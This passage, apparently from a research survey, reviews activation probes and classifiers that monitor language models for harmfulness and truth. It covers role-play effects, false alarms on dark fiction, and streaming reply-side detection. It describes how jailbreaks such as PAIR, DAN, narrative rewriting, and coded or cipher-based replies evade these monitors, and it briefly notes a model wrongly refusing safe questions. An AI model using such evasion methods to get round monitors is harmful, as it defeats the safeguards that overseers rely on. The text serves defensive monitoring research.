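von Klinski and colleagues provide the strongest evidence for the rival explanation. They built tests in which truth conflicts with one other feature at a time:

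- **Likelihood.** Earlier examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, which makes the false answer more probable.
- **Persona belief.** The model plays someone who privately holds a false belief, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, but whom the prompt doesn't tell to express it.
- **Compliance.** The prompt asks for an answer in square brackets, but the correct answer comes in round ones and only the wrong answer follows the instruction.

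In Llama 3.3 70B, most of the earlier probes still ranked the truth above the persona's private belief, several of them perfectly or almost perfectly. On the compliance test, all but one ranked the wrong answer that followed the instruction above the correct answer, and the exception ranked answers backwards on the persona-belief test. The character's instructions therefore affected these probes more than its beliefs did.

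Their own probe, whose training data included instructions to answer falsely, made no ranking errors on these three tests in Llama. It scored at least 0.900 AUROC on the persona tests in all three models, including Gemma 3 27B, the main model in the long-conversation experiments. It performed worst on fictional personas, such as a wizard from Harry Potter or a Party member from *1984*.

Those instructions closely resemble the opposite-day examples that failed to stabilize the other probe. However, von Klinski and colleagues tested only single questions under a short persona prompt, discarded questions that the ordinary assistant didn't answer correctly and consistently, and read the activations at the end of the reply instead of at a "Yes" or "No". Any of these differences could explain why only one probe held up.

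An experiment with historical characters also suggests that a role can change what a model says without much effect on how it represents truth. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B play figures such as Darwin. They compared false statements the character would have believed, such as that light travels through an invisible aether, with false statements on the same topics that he would have rejected. When the model was in character, the believed statements scored slightly higher for truth than the rejected ones, but they still scored as false.

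After training on 300 answers in character, Llama's truth scores for the character's false beliefs rose by only 0.05, on a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. When a user challenged these claims, the model defended them 14% of the time and often backed down while staying in character. A deeper form of character training raised the scores by 0.12 and the defense rate to 62%. The effect may therefore vary between roles, since a role adopted from a prompt can leave the truth signal almost the same, while extensive training begins to change it.

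In the long conversations, the model's turns had repeatedly asserted claims about the topic of the later questions, whereas a prompt to play Darwin includes no such history. This repetition could change how the model represents the topic, or it could strengthen a feature that the probe, but not the model, confuses with truth. In Gemma 4 31B, an earlier probe was almost perfect on all three of von Klinski and colleagues' tests but fell to 0.171 when both answers came under the same persona prompt. They interpret the drop as a sign of another, unidentified confound, but it would also be expected if the persona had changed the representation.

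The most direct test would be to run von Klinski and colleagues' probe on the consciousness and chakra conversations without retraining it. If it still ranked the true answers higher, the truth signal would still be present after the role-play, and the original probe would have failed to detect it. A failure would be harder to interpret, because von Klinski and colleagues' probe may have a confound of its own. Researchers could then search for any direction that separates true from false answers both before and after the role-play, and check whether changing the activations along it changes how the model reasons about the topic.

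For harmfulness, the equivalent experiment would place matched harmful and harmless requests after a long conversation in character, and again after a story containing the same lines. Two probes would score both sets, one trained only on plain requests and the other on both plain requests and role-play. If only the first probe failed, the main cause would be its training data.

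## Why do probes fire on harmless dark fiction?

Flawed training data can also cause the opposite error, in which a probe gives a harmless story a high score because its theme is dark. The error rate would be fairly simple to measure. A tester could collect crime, horror and war stories that give no usable help with causing harm, score them with a harmfulness probe at a fixed threshold, and compare the results with those for plain questions on the same subjects. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

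The available evidence is indirect. Some researchers have tested harmfulness probes on harmless requests that sound alarming but aren't fiction. Others have tested different detectors on creative writing or on text labeled as fiction.

### Phrasing and alarming words

In *False Sense of Security* (Findings of ACL 2026), Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) studied what harmfulness probes learn from the usual training data. They trained probes on public datasets of harmful and harmless requests, using the model's last-layer activations at the final token of each request. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new requests from the same datasets.

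The researchers then gave the same task to naive Bayes classifiers, which had no access to a language model. These classifiers count how often each word or short run of words occurs in the harmful and harmless examples, and use the counts to label new text. They were 84% to 100% accurate, and most exceeded 95%. A probe could therefore do very well on these datasets without detecting harm. This doesn't prove that the probes relied on words, since two classifiers can succeed on easy data for different reasons.

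In a second experiment, GPT-4o replaced the harmful content of each request with something innocent while preserving its grammar and length, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. Probes on three open models were at least 98.6% accurate on the original requests, but only 8.0% to 37.0% accurate on the rewritten ones. All the rewritten requests were harmless, so the least accurate probe, on Gemma 3 4B, wrongly flagged 92% of them.

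When GPT-4o reworded the cleaned requests, accuracy rose again to between 82.7% and 100%, so phrasing caused most of these false alarms. Some fiction requests, such as one for a ghost story, may avoid them because they have little in common with a blunt how-to question, but a request for a scene showing how a thief opens a safe is closer to one.

Dark fiction's vocabulary also contributes to probes firing on it. Wang and colleagues' probes flagged 40% to 80% of the safe questions in XSTest, which use much of the same vocabulary. One of these questions is about how to kill a Python process (a running computer program).

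When the researchers trained these probes on one harmful dataset and tested them on two others, the probes caught between 0% and 43% of the harmful requests, so they weren't simply oversensitive. They had learned what harmful requests looked like in one collection, which led to misses and false alarms elsewhere.

### False alarms on requests that sound harmful

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) used XSTest to train probes on four open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and no chat training. XSTest's safe questions come with unsafe ones that use the same alarming words, so a probe can't separate the two by those words alone. Tsatsos then tested the probes on prompts from other sources, including 1,319 from OR-Bench, a benchmark of requests that sound harmful but that its moderation process judged safe, and 500 ordinary instructions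 from the Alpaca dataset.

At the default threshold, an estimated 50% chance that a prompt is unsafe, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the OR-Bench prompts but only 0% to 3% of the ordinary instructions. They caught 59% to 81% of a set of toxic prompts. Training on harmless questions with alarming words evidently didn't prevent false alarms on other harmless prompts that sound alarming. Tsatsos also applied the same probes to reasoning models built from the four originals, and there the probes flagged 38% to 68% of the OR-Bench prompts.

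*The Entanglement Wall* tests a harder comparison. Its harmless requests share a topic and a similar form with harmful ones but ask for legitimate work, such as analyzing a malicious program instead of deploying it. The probes learned from blunt harmful requests and ordinary instructions, with thresholds chosen to catch about 95% of the blunt requests. The table compares the share of harmless text flagged in all three studies:

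| Harmless text | Study | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions | Tsatsos | 0–3% |
| OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful | Tsatsos | 29–42% |
| Safe XSTest questions | Wang and colleagues | 40–80% |
| Safe XSTest questions | *The Entanglement Wall* | 0–1.2% |
| Legitimate requests on harmful topics | *The Entanglement Wall* | 69–99% |

None of these test sets consists of fiction. XSTest has 25 questions about the privacy of fictional characters, but these are factual questions, not requests for stories.

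The two studies got very different results on the same XSTest questions. Wang and colleagues used the last token in the last layer. The probes in *The Entanglement Wall* used the largest value of each activation entry across all tokens, in a layer chosen for its accuracy. Those probes' thresholds came from blunt harmful requests, which scored well above the safe XSTest questions. Because the studies differ in several of these choices, comparing their results doesn't show which one explains the gap.

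The last two rows come from the same probes at the same thresholds, so a probe can pass XSTest and still flag almost every legitimate request about a harmful topic. The matched topics are probably the better guide to how probes handle fiction. Many XSTest questions use a violent word in a harmless sense, such as "kill" for stopping a program, and a model can detect that sense from the context. In a murder scene, "kill" has its usual meaning. The story is harmless because it doesn't help anyone commit a murder, which is harder to detect than a second meaning of a word.

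The 69–99% range also depends on the type of probe and its threshold. Three other types of classifier, trained on the same data, flagged only 0% to 21% of the legitimate requests. But they caught only 20% to 67% of the matching harmful ones, compared with 94% to 100% for the original probes.

Some of the apparent false alarms may be labelling errors. OR-Bench's labels came from its own moderation process, and a single researcher labelled the matched pairs. A language model later checked all the matched requests and agreed with 94.2% of the researcher's labels, so errors in those labels are unlikely to explain most of the false alarms.

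### Do the probes detect anything besides words?

Both studies also trained classifiers that used only the text. On OR-Bench, Tsatsos's best text classifier scored an AUROC of 0.640, while the probes scored 0.669 to 0.840. On the matched pairs in *The Entanglement Wall*, text classifiers scored 0.535 to 0.567, little better than guessing, and the probes scored 0.701 to 0.860. Activations therefore carry some information about harm that simple word counts miss.

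But a probe that detects harm can also respond to alarming language, as the probe in the earlier worked example did when it flagged a lurid but harmless story. Tsatsos similarly concludes that the probes partly detect the appearance of harm, which a grim chapter has even when it is harmless.

The threshold may also need to change with the kind of text. When Tsatsos set the threshold to catch 90% of the unsafe XSTest questions, the probes caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts. A threshold that works for short questions could also be wrong for stories, but we can't tell from these results whether it would be too high or too low.

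### Text with a fictional label

A probe that detects high-stakes conversations, rather than harmfulness, has also flagged explicitly fictional text. A conversation is high-stakes if it could lead to serious harm or large benefits. In *Red-teaming Activation Probes using Prompted LLMs*, Blandfort and Graham (2025) tested this probe on Llama 3.3 70B by having GPT-5 write low-stakes conversations designed to trigger it. A second model judged the stakes, and GPT-5 used the results to improve its next attempts.

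One way to make the probe fire on harmless text was to combine a high-stakes subject, certain trigger words and a statement that the situation was fictional, a mock-up or a training exercise. In the published example, a user asked for a fictional briefing by a treasury and a central bank during a funding crisis, and made clear that it was for a class. The request listed emergency lending, systemic risk and other features of a real crisis. The probe flagged the conversation despite the repeated disclaimers.

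The experiment doesn't show that the word "fictional" contributed to the alarm. GPT-5 had to produce a conversation that the probe would flag and the judge would call low-stakes. The financial vocabulary may have set off the probe, while the disclaimer led the judge to rate the conversation low-stakes. Blandfort and Graham don't report a score for the same briefing without the disclaimer, so we can't tell whether the disclaimer raised the score, lowered it or made no difference.

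The success rate also doesn't show how often ordinary writers would cause false alarms, because they aren't searching for the probe's weaknesses. GPT-5 caused a false alarm in 20% of its first attempts and in 88% of its attempts in the second half of the run, after it had learned from feedback. Three other models succeeded in only 6% to 18% of their attempts overall. A novelist's thriller about a banking collapse could still contain the same vocabulary by accident.

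Alarming detail caused similar errors in conversations with no fictional label. A version of the probe on Qwen3 8B flagged a conversation in which a user deciding whether to buy a 99-cent set of digital brushes mentioned statutory damages and arbitration. GPT-5 also set off this probe with conversations in which emergency-room patients asked a chatbot about the Wi-Fi or a water fountain. If the hospital setting made these trivial questions look serious to the probe, a hospital drama might also set it off.

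Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) report in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* that their deception probe sometimes fires on text about deception even when the model's reply is honest. Such a probe might flag a story about a con artist although the model isn't deceiving the user. A harmfulness probe would make a similar mistake if it fired on a story that depicts a crime without helping anyone commit one.

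### Long stories and stray tokens

Stories also tend to be longer than the questions in these test sets, and length can cause false alarms by itself. Suppose a probe flags a text if any one token exceeds the threshold, and each token in a harmless text has a small chance p of doing so. If the tokens were independent, the chance of a false alarm on a text of n tokens would be

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each token has a 1 in 100,000 chance of triggering a false alarm, a 50-token question has about a 0.05% chance of triggering one, and a 2,000-token chapter has about a 2% chance. The chapter's chance is 40 times higher only because it is longer.

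Real token scores aren't independent, because neighbouring tokens share a context and often score high together. This dependence would usually make the chance of a false alarm rise more slowly with length. Averaging scores over a window of neighbouring tokens helps with isolated odd words, but it helps less with a battle scene that stays violent for several pages. A developer who sets the threshold using short requests could therefore see more false alarms on chapters than they expected from their tests.

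### Text classifiers on creative writing

The closest evidence on real stories comes from guard models, which are language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe. They process the text directly instead of using another model's activations, so their error rates don't carry over to probes. Their results can still show whether creative writing is unusually likely to be flagged.

Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, ran two guard models on text that other language models had generated. Llama Guard 3 flagged 77 of 14,800 creative-writing samples (0.5%), and Qwen3Guard flagged 422 (2.9%). Of 15,448 computer code samples, Llama Guard 3 flagged 8 (0.05%) and Qwen3Guard flagged 3 (0.02%). Cho and colleagues attribute the higher rates for creative writing to dark fiction and horror themes.

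Not all of these flags are false alarms. To test whether seemingly harmless training data can pass social biases from one model to another, the researchers had weakened the safety training of the models that wrote the samples and prompted those models with stereotypes. They removed samples that mentioned the targeted groups, but other objectionable text remained. For example, it could be reasonable to flag the reply that advised a horror writer to build a story entirely on ethnic stereotypes, or the one that recommended Adolf Hitler's paintings as inspiration for a nature poem, both of which were flagged.

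The rate on dark stories may also be much higher than the low overall rates suggest. The samples covered creative writing in general, including love stories and advice to writers, and nobody sorted them by theme. If one sample in ten were dark and Qwen3Guard flagged only dark samples, it would have flagged 29% of them.

### Harmless requests that score low

Other results suggest that a harmfulness probe won't necessarily fire on a harmless request just because it sounds bad. The Llama 2 version of Zhao and colleagues' detector flagged none of the safe XSTest questions that Llama 2 had wrongly refused. So a model's refusal to write a horror scene doesn't imply that a probe would flag the request.

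The detector's low scores on short, familiar questions are encouraging, but they may not carry over to fiction such as a war novel, because the same detector flagged most of the safe examples in a set of real chatbot conversations.

The rate of false alarms on dark fiction remains uncertain. It is probably higher than the rate on ordinary requests, because alarming topics and vocabulary have raised the rate in several tests. The size of the increase probably depends on the probe's training data, its threshold, and the harms it covers. For example, a probe for cyberattacks may flag a thriller about hackers but not a war novel.

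### How much fiction do people ask for?

Even a high error rate on stories would cause few false alarms if stories were a tiny share of use. In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) estimated that share in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT models. Between April 2023 and May 2024, users got free access in exchange for agreeing to the release of their conversations.

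The researchers used a language model to classify whether the user was asking for fiction in each English conversation, based on the first three exchanges. They defined fiction broadly, to include role-play, fan fiction, erotica and "what if" questions about existing characters. On 300 conversations that they also labelled by hand, 97% of those the model classed as fiction were fiction, and it found 94% of the fiction. It classed 195,271 of the 573,453 conversations (34%) as fiction.

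Suppose a service has a million conversations with the same share of fiction, and its developers accept false alarms on 0.1% of all conversations, or 1,000 in total. A probe that flags 1% of harmless fiction would produce

1,000,000 × 0.34 × 0.01 = 3,400 false alarms

if essentially all the fiction is harmless. That is more than three times the whole allowance before counting any errors on other conversations. To stay within it, the probe could flag at most 0.29% of fiction, and then only if it made no mistakes anywhere else.

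The result depends heavily on the 34% figure, and 2% of the people who asked for fiction produced more than 80% of the fiction conversations. When Gupta and colleagues counted only one conversation per user, fiction's share fell to 7.1%. At that share, the same 1% error rate gives 710 false alarms. That leaves 290 of the 1,000 allowed false alarms for the other 929,000 conversations, or an error rate of about 0.03%.

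The share of conversations is the relevant number for a service that checks every conversation, because a heavy user's hundredth story can cause a false alarm, like the first. But WildChat may have unusually many heavy users who write stories. It was free, required no account and may have attracted people who wanted to test the model's limits, so 34% could be too high for a general assistant. The figure could also be too low for a service built around fictional characters, such as Character.AI.

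The problem can arise even if most of this fiction isn't dark. WildChat marks a conversation as toxic if either of two automatic classifiers flags any part of it. That label applies to 35% of the fiction and, by subtraction, to about 7% of everything else. If all of a probe's false alarms on fiction were on stories with this label, a probe that flagged 1% of fiction overall would flag about 2.9% of those stories.

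About 27% of the fiction conversations were sexually explicit, and the classifiers may have been right to label many of them toxic, so the toxic labels can't all be counted as false alarms. A probe for weapons or cyberattacks shouldn't flag these conversations, but the labels don't show whether it would.

### Who bears the cost?

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the service does next. If it blocks the reply, the writer loses a scene or has to make it milder. If it sends the conversation to a slower and more accurate classifier, the service pays for the extra computing and the user may have to wait. If it sends the conversation to a human reviewer, a stranger reads the writer's private draft.

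Some writers would get far more false alarms than others. If the probe misfired equally often on all the fiction in WildChat, the most active 2% of fiction users would receive more than 80% of the false alarms. In practice, the false alarms could be even more concentrated, because many heavy users repeatedly ask for the same story with small changes. One user revised a time-travel romance in more than 30 similar conversations. If a horror writer did the same and the premise set off the probe once, it would probably do so in later drafts. Even with an average error rate of 1%, some writers could therefore be interrupted constantly while most users never were.

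False alarms can also hide real misuse. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, as in the earlier example, the 3,400 false alarms from fiction would outnumber correct alarms 34 to 1, even if the probe caught every harmful conversation. Reviewers would spend most of their time reading stories and might become quicker to dismiss a case that looks like fiction.

The developers could raise the threshold until the stories passed, but the probe would miss more harmful requests of every kind, and the harm would shift to the victims of misuse. Raising it only for fiction would limit the extra misses to requests that look like fiction, but it would give people seeking dangerous instructions a reason to ask for them in a story.

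## Can a detector follow what the model actually writes?

A separate threshold for fiction might be unnecessary if the detector scored the reply instead of the prompt. The same framed prompt can lead to a refusal, a harmless scene or usable instructions, because models usually choose each token partly at random. Only the instructions are dangerous, but a probe that reads just the prompt gives all three the same score.

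Replies are also harder to disguise than requests. A user can reword a request, add a persona or hide its purpose in a plot, but the reply is useful to them only if it contains instructions they can understand.

Kramár and colleagues tested a probe that reads only requests, but they still needed the model's replies. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite cyberattack requests as narratives, which could have removed the harmful goal from some of them. To rule this out, they had another model grade the replies.

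### Grading a reply by its usable content

The grader compared each reply with the one that a version of Gemini without safety training gave to the original, plainly worded request. An attack counted as successful only if the monitor failed to flag the prompt and the reply was at least as harmful as the comparison. If the rewriting had made the request innocent, the reply would fail this test.

Cunningham and colleagues graded replies to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each question, language models wrote a rubric, a list of details that a harmful answer would contain. Several more model calls checked which details a reply included. A reply counted as harmful if it included at least half as many of these details as the reply from a model without safeguards.

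*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) gave a text classifier similar instructions about biological weapons. The classifier had to answer "yes" if a conversation offered actionable guidance, even in a hypothetical or academic framing, and "no" if the biology clearly served purposes such as medicine, history or education. Neither list includes fiction, but the rule about actionable guidance would cover fiction that offers it.

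All these criteria resemble the earlier rule of labelling a passage by whether it would give usable help outside its story. They are harder to apply to fiction than to a direct answer. A rubric that counts details gives a common safety precaution the same weight as the one step that is hard to find elsewhere. A story that reveals only that step could therefore score below the cutoff, while one with a dozen facts from an encyclopedia could score above it.

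Fiction also contains deliberate mistakes. A novelist may give a bomb-maker a method that sounds convincing but doesn't work, and a grader that can't check the chemistry may count it as usable. A grader could also miss real steps if they are spread over several characters' dialogue and it scores each passage separately.

Even direct replies can be somewhat hard to grade. Cunningham and colleagues added separate filters to remove refusals that the rubric would otherwise have counted. In the role-play experiments described earlier, the judges were uncertain about thousands of the replies they labelled as harmful help. How often these graders err on stories is unknown, so a probe that disagrees with a grader isn't necessarily wrong.

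### Harm signals in the first 32 tokens

Chua and colleagues looked for a harm signal in the activations while the model was writing. They averaged the activations over the first 32 tokens of each reply, which is roughly two dozen words. To obtain harmful replies, they removed the refusal direction from the model's activations as it answered harmful requests. They also collected refusals of harmful requests and ordinary replies to safe ones. This gave them two reply-side directions:

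harmfulness direction = mean of harmful replies − mean of harmless replies

refusal direction = mean of refusals − mean of harmful replies

They then scaled each direction to length 1.

Measuring the reply instead of the request matters most for PAIR, in which another language model keeps rewriting the request. In Llama-3.1-8B, successful PAIR prompts scored low for harmfulness, but the replies to them clustered with replies to plain harmful requests. Replies to DAN, the persona prompt, joined the same cluster, though DAN prompts had already scored high. Replies to CodeAttack, which disguises a request as a programming task, stayed outside that cluster. They differed from harmless replies but showed only a moderate harm signal. The pattern in Qwen2.5-7B was broadly similar.

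A reply-side probe could therefore catch some attacks that a prompt-side probe misses, but it would probably need its own training data. In Qwen, the prompt-side and reply-side harmfulness directions have a cosine similarity of only 0.19 at layer 12 and 0.31 at layer 27, so weights learned from requests wouldn't transfer well to replies.

The clusters may make detection look easier than it is in practice. Chua and colleagues measured each type of prompt at the token position where its signal peaked, because different attacks peak at different points in the reply. A deployed detector has to check every position, because the type of attack isn't known in advance, and this gives harmless replies more chances to score high.

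### Does the direction track harm or topic?

Chua and colleagues conclude that the model recognizes harmful content while generating it. Their comparison doesn't establish this, because the harmless replies came from ordinary safe prompts and so differed from the harmful ones in topic as well as in usefulness to a criminal. A murder scene with no usable method might fall in either cluster, or between them.

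The published directions are another reason for doubt. At layer 27, the reply-side harmfulness and refusal directions have a cosine similarity of 0.27 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen. The refusal direction points from harmful replies to refusals, so a positive similarity means that refusals lie further along the harmfulness direction than harmful replies do.

A two-dimensional example shows why. Suppose the mean harmless reply is at (0, 0), the mean harmful reply at (4, 0) and the mean refusal at (7, 3). The harmfulness direction is (1, 0), and the refusal direction is parallel to (3, 3). Their cosine similarity is about 0.71, close to the value in Qwen. The harmless reply scores 0 for harmfulness, the harmful one 4 and the refusal 7.

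A refusal gives no usable help, so this direction must respond to something else in the text. It may respond to the topic, or to the harmful request earlier in the conversation, since the activations for each reply token also depend on the prompt. A detector might ignore refusals without tracking usable help, and it could then still flag a harmless scene about a poisoner, which would share the same topic and might follow a similar request.

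Timing adds to the problem in fiction. A persona asked a blunt question may start answering immediately, but the first 32 tokens of a story may describe only the weather. A high harmfulness score at that point can't come from instructions the model hasn't written yet. It could equally reflect the request or what the model is about to write.

A better control would use several replies to the same framed prompt. Graders would separate atmospheric scenes from those with usable instructions, and the probe would score only the reply tokens. Both groups would then share the same request and topic, so a consistent difference in scores would have to come from the replies. For fiction, the set should include both grim and mild scenes without usable detail.

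### Why the request still matters

A detector that ignored the request would have a different weakness. Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could evade a classifier that read only the reply if they made the model write in coded language. In some attacks, the model replaced the names of chemicals with those of harmless substances, such as food flavorings. In others, it used riddles and metaphors that only someone who had seen the prompt could decode. This is a particular concern for fiction, because a magic potion recipe may be harmless fantasy or real instructions with the names changed.

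Cunningham and colleagues therefore developed an exchange classifier, which checks the reply together with the conversation that led to it. Their first version was a fine-tuned language model rather than a probe. It checked the text of the prompt and kept checking the exchange as the guarded model wrote its reply.

They compared the exchange classifier with an older system that used separate classifiers for the prompt and the reply. Paid testers looked for jailbreaks that worked on most of the eight weapons questions. They found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts against the older system and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. The exchange classifier's rate was less than half the older system's, but the difference could be due to chance, because even at the older system's rate, 226,000 attempts would have produced only about four vulnerabilities. The two systems also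 guarded different Claude models.

Coded replies can be less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack that split up the request and disguised the reply, and to 49% under another. Neither attack used fiction or codes that depend on the prompt, so we can't assume that turning instructions into a fairy tale would reduce their usefulness as much.

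A probe may be able to follow coded text if the model it monitors understands the code. He et al. encoded users' messages with five ciphers and scored them with probes trained on plain text. When Llama-3.1-8B couldn't read the ciphers, the probes' AUROC was only 57% to 67%. After the researchers fine-tuned the model to read them, the same probes reached 96% to 99%. The probes evidently responded to meaning the model had recovered, not just to the characters. Metaphors in a story may be harder to follow than ciphers, however, because their meaning can depend on several pages of context rather than a fixed key.

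### Combining token scores

Whichever text a detector reads, its result depends on how it combines the token scores. Kramár and colleagues compared several rules, which they tested on requests but which could also apply to replies. One alternative to the simple mean is an exponential moving average, which updates a running score after each token. If zₜ is the score of token t, the running score is

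mₜ = a·zₜ + (1 − a)·mₜ₋₁

The weight a controls how quickly the running score mₜ responds to new tokens. The detector uses the highest mₜ, so a short harmful passage can trigger it even in a long text.

An attention probe learns a second set of weights that set how much each token counts towards a weighted average. MultiMax instead uses several scoring heads, each with its own weights, and adds up the highest token score from each head. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests combines the two ideas by computing attention-weighted averages over windows of 10 tokens and using the highest one.

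The results show how much depends on this choice. These are the error rates at the thresholds the researchers chose:

| Detector | Misses: attacks in long texts | Misses: narrative attacks | False alarms: ordinary long texts | False alarms: harmless security conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.1% | 47.6% | 0.5% | 8.2% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 14.2% | 13.6% | 75.4% |
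| Attention probe | 87.9% | 43.4% | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| Attention-trained probe, MultiMax | 0.0% | 3.9% | 44.0% | 70.5% |
| Selected probe | 3.0% | 42.5% | 1.2% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 6.1% | 20.7% | 0.7% | 19.7% |

The long texts are mostly computer code, and the harmless ones average more than 900,000 tokens. The mean misses almost every attack because the surrounding code dilutes the harmful request. The attention probe does little better because its weights are also spread across all the tokens. MultiMax catches every attack but flags 44% of ordinary long texts. Both errors may be smaller in fiction, since a novel is much shorter than these files, but detecting a single dangerous paragraph in a chapter is the same kind of problem.

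The selected probe handles length well but misses 42.5% of the narrative attacks, compared with 8.6% of short, plain attacks and 2.4% of requests altered with existing jailbreaks, such as added suffixes. This fits the earlier pattern in PAIR and DAN, where rewriting a request hid it better than adding text around it.

The narrative attacks are the closest the Gemini tests come to fictional framing, but they don't show how often the probe misses harmful requests in ordinary stories, because an automated search had improved the instructions for writing them. The search rewarded attacks that evaded the monitor and produced harmful replies. The researchers also don't report scores for harmless requests rewritten in the same way, so it's unclear whether the rewriting shifted the scores of harmful and harmless requests alike or narrowed the gap between them.

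The probes with the fewest misses on narratives also raised the most false alarms on harmless security conversations. This is partly because of where their thresholds lie, so the table doesn't prove that they are worse at separating harmful from harmless text. But a developer who chose a probe by its misses alone would pick one that flags about 70% of the harmless security conversations.

These failures are a reason to check the reply as well. When a narrative attack succeeds, the grader has found harmful content in the model's reply, so a detector that reads the reply has evidence that the prompt-side probe lacked. Kramár and colleagues call probes on model outputs an important direction for future work.

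### Scoring a reply while the model writes it

Cunningham and colleagues trained probes to estimate at every token how likely an exchange is to be harmful. This training is difficult because each label applies to the whole exchange. Suppose two stories have the same harmless opening, but only one goes on to describe how to make a nerve agent. If the probe has to predict each story's label from the first sentence, the best it can do is give both a 50% chance of being harmful, so it would treat an innocent opening as suspicious.

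Their solution is to give most of the training weight to the parts of the exchange that the probe already considers harmful. They first average the token scores over each window of 16 tokens. If sₜ is the average for the window ending at token t, its weight in training is

weight of window t = exp(sₜ) / sum of exp(s) over all windows

A window that scores +4 therefore counts about 3,000 times as much as one that scores −4. The probe can score the shared opening low in both stories with little penalty, as long as it scores the nerve-agent passage high. In a harmless story, a single high-scoring window incurs a heavy penalty, because one alarm is enough to stop the reply.

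The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to extract information about weapons. They used activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 and set the threshold so that the probe would refuse 0.1% of WildChat exchanges. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded, which was close to the result for a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5 classifier, but the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

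By the earlier calculation, the 0.1% limit on refusals also means that the probe flagged at most about 0.29% of the fiction in the sample, if the sample had WildChat's overall share of fiction. We can infer little from this limit about how the probe treats the darkest stories. If only one story in 1,000 involved a plague or a nerve agent, the probe could have flagged all of them and stayed well below 0.29%.

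In the final system, the probe doesn't refuse anything by itself. When its score exceeds a threshold, a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5 classifier reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Anthropic ran this system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic in December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05%, so fewer than one in 100 exchanges sent to the second stage were flagged. A dark story that triggers the probe would usually use some extra computing time without interrupting the writer, provided the second classifier doesn't make the same mistake. The probe and the second classifier are less likely to make the same mistake than two text classifiers are, because their scores on jailbreak attempts are less correlated.

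Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system and found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. None found a jailbreak that got the model to answer all eight questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. These totals combine every kind of jailbreak, so we can't calculate a separate miss rate for stories or personas. They also apply only to weapons, where developers can define harm narrowly.

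### Requiring more than one high-scoring window

A probe trained this way can still depend heavily on a few words. He et al. tried to prevent this with Top-K pooling, which scores each training exchange by averaging its eight highest-scoring 16-token windows. Training pushes down all eight scores for a harmless exchange and needs all eight to be fairly high for a harmful one.

The windows overlap, so eight consecutive ones cover only 23 tokens, and a single short passage can meet the requirement without evidence from elsewhere in the text. This makes the requirement weaker, but it helps catch one dangerous paragraph in a long story.

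A single word can make the pooled score positive. Suppose every token scores −1 except for one alarming name that scores +31. Each 16-token window that contains the name averages (31 − 15)/16 = +1. There are 16 such windows, so the average of the top eight is also +1. The pooling rule alone can't remove this spike, although training on harmless examples pushes the probe toward a lower score for the name.

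He and colleagues add a penalty that targets spikes more directly. For each harmless exchange, they compute how much the window scores vary, giving more weight to windows that look harmful:

penalty = Σ pₜ·(sₜ − μ)² / Σ pₜ

Here pₜ is a weight between 0 and 1 that rises with the window's score, and μ is the weighted average score. A harmless text with one sharp peak in its scores gets a larger penalty than one with uniform scores. The penalty doesn't apply to harmful exchanges, because those may contain real evidence of harm in separate places, and smoothing it away made detection worse in several tests.

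They report that the combined method catches 35.55% more harmful exchanges than strong streaming probes at a 1% false-alarm rate. They also used a version of AUROC that focuses on false-alarm rates between 0.1% and 10%. In biological tests on Llama-3.1-8B, this measure rose from 65.35% for their version of the sliding-window probe to 78.83% with Top-K pooling, and to 82.15% when they added the penalty.

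These averages include two test sets on which the new probe scored very differently. It scored 96.00% on the set whose harmless examples were general chatbot conversations, but only 68.29% on a set of conversations about biology, though this was still well ahead of the other probes. Harmless dark fiction is more like the biology set, since it shares subject matter with the harmful examples.

The source of the activations matters too. Most of the directions discussed so far come from the residual stream. In He and colleagues' tests on chemical weapons, probes on MLP outputs scored 6.6 to 12 points higher on the same measure than probes on the residual stream. A weak result from a residual-stream probe therefore doesn't show that the model lacks the relevant information.

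He and colleagues also give a few examples that involve fiction. In two of them, a science-fiction novelist asks for believable names for invented diseases and mentions some modelled on Ebola or brucellosis. The sliding-window probe classified both requests as harmful, but the new probe didn't. In two others, players ask for advice on a computer game about spreading a disease, and most of the probes wrongly flagged them.

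These examples are more direct evidence of false alarms on fiction than the benchmarks provide, but the researchers chose them to illustrate successes and failures, so we can't use them to estimate how often novelists or players would set off either probe. The scores in the novelist examples are also for the request, so they don't test whether a probe can distinguish a harmless story from a harmful one as the model writes it.

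A larger test used 448 innocent prompts that contained words associated with biological weapons, in settings such as crossword clues and translations. All the probes and a fine-tuned text classifier did worse on these prompts than on the main tests. Better pooling reduces the influence of alarming words but does not eliminate it. The new probe's AUROC was 1.53 points higher than the sliding-window probe's on Llama and 2.66 points higher on Qwen3-8B.

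He and colleagues acknowledge that long expert conversations remain difficult, because sustained technical discussion can produce a steady signal that resembles harmful planning. A techno-thriller with several pages of laboratory scenes could produce the same signal. Requiring a consistent signal helps when a story contains one alarming name, but not when the whole chapter is about an outbreak.

### How early can the alarm come?

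A detector that checks only the prompt can raise an alarm before the model writes anything, but that is when it has the least evidence about the reply. The evidence grows as the model writes, but the user may be reading at the same time and may have any harmful instructions before the reply is complete.

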